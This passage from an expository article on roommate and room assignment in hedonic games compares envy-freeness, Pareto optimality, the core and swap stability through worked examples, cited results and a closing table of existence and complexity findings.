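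When the rooms differ, the officer can still combine two-person stability with Pareto optimality if friendships are mutual and all values are yes-or-no. Every swap that two people want then raises the total value, so an assignment with the greatest total has no such swap and is also Pareto optimal. However, finding any Pareto optimal assignment is NP-hard, because such an assignment must give everyone a friend and a room they like whenever that is possible.

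### Envy-freeness and Pareto optimality

An envy-free assignment, in which nobody prefers anyone else's place, can still leave everyone worse off than another assignment would. Suppose a and b share East, and c and d share West. Each person values their current roommate at 1 and the other two people at 0, and values their current room at 0 and the other room at 1, so everyone gets 1. Anyone who took a place in the other room would gain 1 from the room and lose 1 from the change of roommate, so nobody is envious. If the pairs exchanged rooms, everyone would get 2.

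In identical double rooms, an envy-free pairing gives everyone a favourite roommate, so it is Pareto optimal and in the core. In larger rooms, an envy-free assignment can be neither, even if the rooms are identical. Suppose eight people form two rings of four, each person is friends with the two people next to them, and the rooms hold four. The officer splits each ring into two neighbouring pairs and puts one pair from each ring in each room. Everyone has one friend in their room and one in the other room, so nobody is envious. But giving each ring its own room would give everyone two friends, so the assignment is neither Pareto optimal nor in the core.

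In both examples, a better assignment is also envy-free, but such an alternative does not always exist. Suppose four agents form a chain of friends, in which 1 is friends with 2, 2 with 3, and 3 with 4. Agent 1 values East at 2 and agent 3 values it at 1. Agent 4 values West at 2 and agent 2 values it at 1. All other room values are 0.

| East | West | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 | Agent 4 | Who is envious |
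|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 and 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | Nobody |
| 1 and 2 | 3 and 4 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 and 3 |

In an envy-free assignment, agent 1 must live in East, because any place there is worth at least 2 to them and no place in West is worth more than 1. Similarly, agent 4 must live in West. That leaves the two assignments in the table. Only the first is envy-free, but it separates all the friends, and the second is better for agents 1 and 4 and no worse for agents 2 and 3.

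An officer who insists on envy-freeness must refuse this improvement. Refusing seems hard to defend, since 2 and 3 would be no worse off. They would become envious only because 1 and 4 would have friends as roommates.

When everyone has their own room, envy-free rents can always be found, and any assignment with such rents has the greatest total value. *Rent Division with Picky Roommates* shows that when people share rooms, the assignment with the greatest total value may have no envy-free rents.

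### Where Pareto envy-freeness fits

Envy-freeness implies Pareto envy-freeness, which does not imply even four-person stability. If the rooms are identical, every assignment is Pareto envy-free, even when all four occupants of two rooms would gain from an exchange.

Conversely, an assignment can be two-person stable and Pareto optimal without being Pareto envy-free. In the earlier star, agent 1 is the only friend of 2, 3 and 4. Agents 2 and 3 prefer East and 4 prefers West. Suppose agent 1 also prefers East and the officer puts 1 and 2 there. Agents 1 and 2 each have a friend and their favourite room, so they will not swap with anyone, and any other assignment would make at least one of them worse off. However, agent 3 Pareto-envies agent 2.

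No published result seems to combine Pareto envy-freeness with Pareto optimality. The case of two double rooms is easy to settle, though, when friendships are mutual and count equally. The officer starts from a Pareto envy-free assignment, which Gan and colleagues show always exists, and makes any change that helps someone and hurts nobody.

Such a change cannot create Pareto envy. Anyone with Pareto envy afterwards is in the room they like less, with no friends there, which is their worst possible outcome. Since the change did not hurt them, they must have been in the same position before. All their friends were then in the other room, so they already had Pareto envy. The officer can therefore keep making such changes until the assignment is Pareto optimal.

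This argument fails with three or more rooms. An agent may stay in a mid-quality room while a friend moves from a worse room to a better one, which can create Pareto envy. It appears to be an open question whether some assignment always meets both conditions.

The starting point also depends on friendships counting equally. Suppose that in the star, agents 1 and 2 value each other at 3, agents 1 and 3 at 2, and agents 1 and 4 at 1. Agents 1, 2 and 3 prefer East, and agent 4 prefers West. Then every assignment leaves someone with Pareto envy.

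| In West | Who has Pareto envy | What they would gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 4 | West, with 1 |
| 1 and 3 | 1 and 4 | For 1, East, with 2 instead of 3; for 4, West, with 1 |
| 1 and 4 | 1 | East, with 2 instead of 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 2 and 3 | East, with 1 |
| 2 and 4 | 2 | East, with 1 |
| 3 and 4 | 3 | East, with 1 |

These values are symmetric, so a two-person stable assignment exists, but a Pareto envy-free one does not.

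### The core against envy-freeness

When rooms hold four people, there are cases where every assignment in the core leaves some people very envious. Li and colleagues give a family of such examples. The smallest has two rooms and eight people, six of whom are all friends with each other while the other two have no friends.

The officer can put four of the friends together, or three in each room. If four live together, each has the maximum of three friends in the room, so no group blocks. The other two friends live with the two loners and have one friend each. Either of these two would have three if they took a place in the other room.

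Suppose six people who are all friends with each other and two loners share two four-person rooms. Putting three friends and one loner in each room gives the least envy possible, although each friend has two friends in their room and would have three if they took the loner's place in the other room. But any four of the six friends would leave to live together, because each would then have three friends in their room instead of two.

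Both assignments are Pareto optimal, so efficiency gives no reason to prefer one over the other. The conflict grows with the number of people. When n is a multiple of four, the example with n people has n/2 + 2 mutual friends and n/2 − 2 loners.

| People | Friends that someone could gain by taking another's place in the core split | Friends that each member of a blocking group would gain in the even split |
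|---|---|---|
| 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 40 | 18 | 9 |
| 100 | 48 | 24 |

With 100 people, any assignment in the core puts 50 of the 52 friends in one half, where each has 49 friends. The other two have only each other as friends in their half. In the even split, each of the 52 has 25 friends in the same half.

The argument for the core is that 50 people should not have to give up 24 friends each when they could fill a half by themselves. The argument for envy-freeness is that all 52 have the same claim, and the core gives two of them almost nothing. Li and colleagues see the core as protecting groups and envy-freeness as protecting individuals, and say the choice between them depends on the application.

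The core looks better in this case if the officer draws the two unlucky people at random. Each of the 52 can then expect about 47 friends, compared with 25 in the even split. A lottery may be fair enough for a campus tour, but it is less convincing for a dormitory, where the two who lose the draw keep their assignment for a year.

Shah and Viswanathan show that an officer can approximately achieve both guarantees. Their method spreads each person's friends evenly over k groups, which limits both envy and how much people could gain by forming a blocking group. Someone with about 1/k of their friends in their group could get at most about k times as many by living with all of them.

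Because the spread is not exact, a group counts as blocking in the theorem only if every member would have more friends in it than (k + √k) times their present number plus a term of order k√k × log(kΔ), where Δ is the largest number of friends anyone has. The proof does not use the size of the blocking group, so the guarantee also covers groups too large for a room. For the core alone, the best earlier guarantee for any number of groups had a factor of k and an added term of k − 1 friends.

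The theorem gives no useful bound for the example with 100 people, because the constants in the proof give an allowance of nearly 200 friends. The even split does much better than the theorem guarantees. Members of a blocking group would have 49 friends instead of 25, which is less than double, so the split passes the test at factor 2. Before this result, researchers had combined the two aims only for special friendship graphs, such as grids and graphs without cycles.

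### When groups may be any size

In *Stable and Envy-free Partitions in Hedonic Games*, Barrot and Yokoo (2019) consider people who can form groups of any size and may dislike each other. Envy-freeness alone is then easy to guarantee, because nobody envies anyone if everybody is in one group or everybody is alone. Barrot and Yokoo therefore ask whether it is compatible with stability or Pareto optimality.

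A division is individually stable if nobody wants to go off alone or join another group whose members would all accept them. When values are symmetric and additive, such a division always exists, but there may be none that also avoids justified envy.

The example has six people. Persons 1 and 2 value each other at 7, 2 and 3 at 6, 3 and 5 at 5, 2 and 4 at 4, 4 and 5 at 3, 4 and 6 at 3, 3 and 4 at 1, and 5 and 6 at 1. Every other pair is worth −9, so nobody will stay in a group with such a pair.

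- If 1 and 2 form a group, individual stability forces 3, 4 and 5 together. Person 2 would then get 10 instead of 7 by replacing 5, and both 3 and 4 would prefer 2 to 5, so 2's envy is justified.
- If 1 and 2 are apart, 1 is alone. Person 2 will join 1 unless 2 is with 3 and 4, which is worth 10. Persons 5 and 6 then form a group, and 4 leaves to join them, going from 5 to 6.

Barrot and Yokoo prove that deciding whether a division meets both conditions is NP-complete. They also give a nine-person example where no Pareto optimal division avoids justified envy.

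More guarantees can be given together when preferences are top responsive, meaning that people judge a group first by the best set of companions it contains. A Pareto optimal, individually stable and envy-free division then always exists, and a fast algorithm finds one. However, the core may contain no envy-free division. In a four-person example from Barrot and Yokoo, person 1 wants to be alone, and the only core division puts 2 with 3 and leaves 1 and 4 each alone. Person 4 envies 2, because 4 most wants to be with 3. The algorithm removes this envy by adding 4 to the group of 2 and 3, although 2 and 3 would rather be without 4.

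If people instead judge a group first by the worst set of companions in it, a Pareto optimal division without justified envy always exists. Deciding whether an individually stable division can be fully envy-free is NP-complete.

Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010) show in *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* that, for additive values in general, deciding whether any division is both Pareto optimal and envy-free is probably harder than an NP-complete problem. Even checking a proposed division is hard, because it requires ruling out every possible improvement.

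When room sizes are fixed, the officer can no longer avoid envy by putting everyone together or leaving everyone alone, and can't add a third person to a double room. Envy-freeness can therefore fail even when nothing else is required. In the four-person example with two double rooms, person 2 would most like to live with person 1, person 3 with person 2, and person 4 with person 3, so no pairing is envy-free.

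When every room is full, nobody can move alone into another room, so every assignment is individually stable. *Metric Hedonic Games on the Line* (2026) notes that swaps are a more suitable test of stability than single moves when group sizes are fixed, because a single move would change those sizes.

Some guarantees also become easier to combine. When all rooms are identical and hold three people, and friendships are mutual and count equally, the core is never empty. A core assignment has no justified envy, and it stays in the core after any change that hurts nobody. So there is always an assignment that is in the core, Pareto optimal and free of justified envy, although finding one is NP-hard.

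### What exists for each kind of preference

The table below covers additive utility and rooms of equal capacity. "Always" means that a suitable assignment exists in every case, and "may fail" means that there may be none. The table also gives the difficulty of finding an assignment or deciding whether one exists, where researchers have established it or it follows from the arguments above. "Friendships" are mutual and count equally. A dash marks cases with different rooms, where the usual definition of the core does not apply.

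The entries for Pareto optimality in identical double rooms rely on *Pareto optimal coalitions of fixed size* (2019), which reports that a Pareto optimal pairing can be found quickly even when there are ties in preferences. The table has no column for proportional shares because they may be impossible to guarantee in every row.

| Rooms and preferences | Core | Two-person stable | Envy-free | Pareto envy-free | Pareto optimal |
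|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical doubles, any roommate values | May fail; fast without ties, NP-complete with them | May fail; NP-complete | May fail; fast | Always; fast | Always; fast |
| Identical doubles, symmetric values | Always; fast | Always; fast | May fail; fast | Always; fast | Always; fast |
| Different doubles, any values | – | May fail; NP-complete | May fail | May fail | Always; fast without ties, NP-hard with them |
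| Different doubles, symmetric roommate values | – | Always | May fail | May fail | Always; NP-hard |
| Different doubles, friendships | – | Always; fast if room values are yes-or-no | May fail | Always; fast | Always; NP-hard |
| Identical triples, friendships | Always; fast | Always; fast | May fail; NP-complete | Always; fast | Always; NP-hard |
| Identical triples, symmetric values | May fail; NP-hard | Always | May fail; NP-complete | Always; fast | Always; NP-hard |
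| Different triples, friendships | – | Always; fast if room values are yes-or-no | May fail; NP-complete | May fail; complexity not known | Always; NP-hard |
| Identical rooms for four or more, friendships | Not known | Always; fast | May fail; NP-complete for two large rooms | Always; fast | Always; NP-hard |
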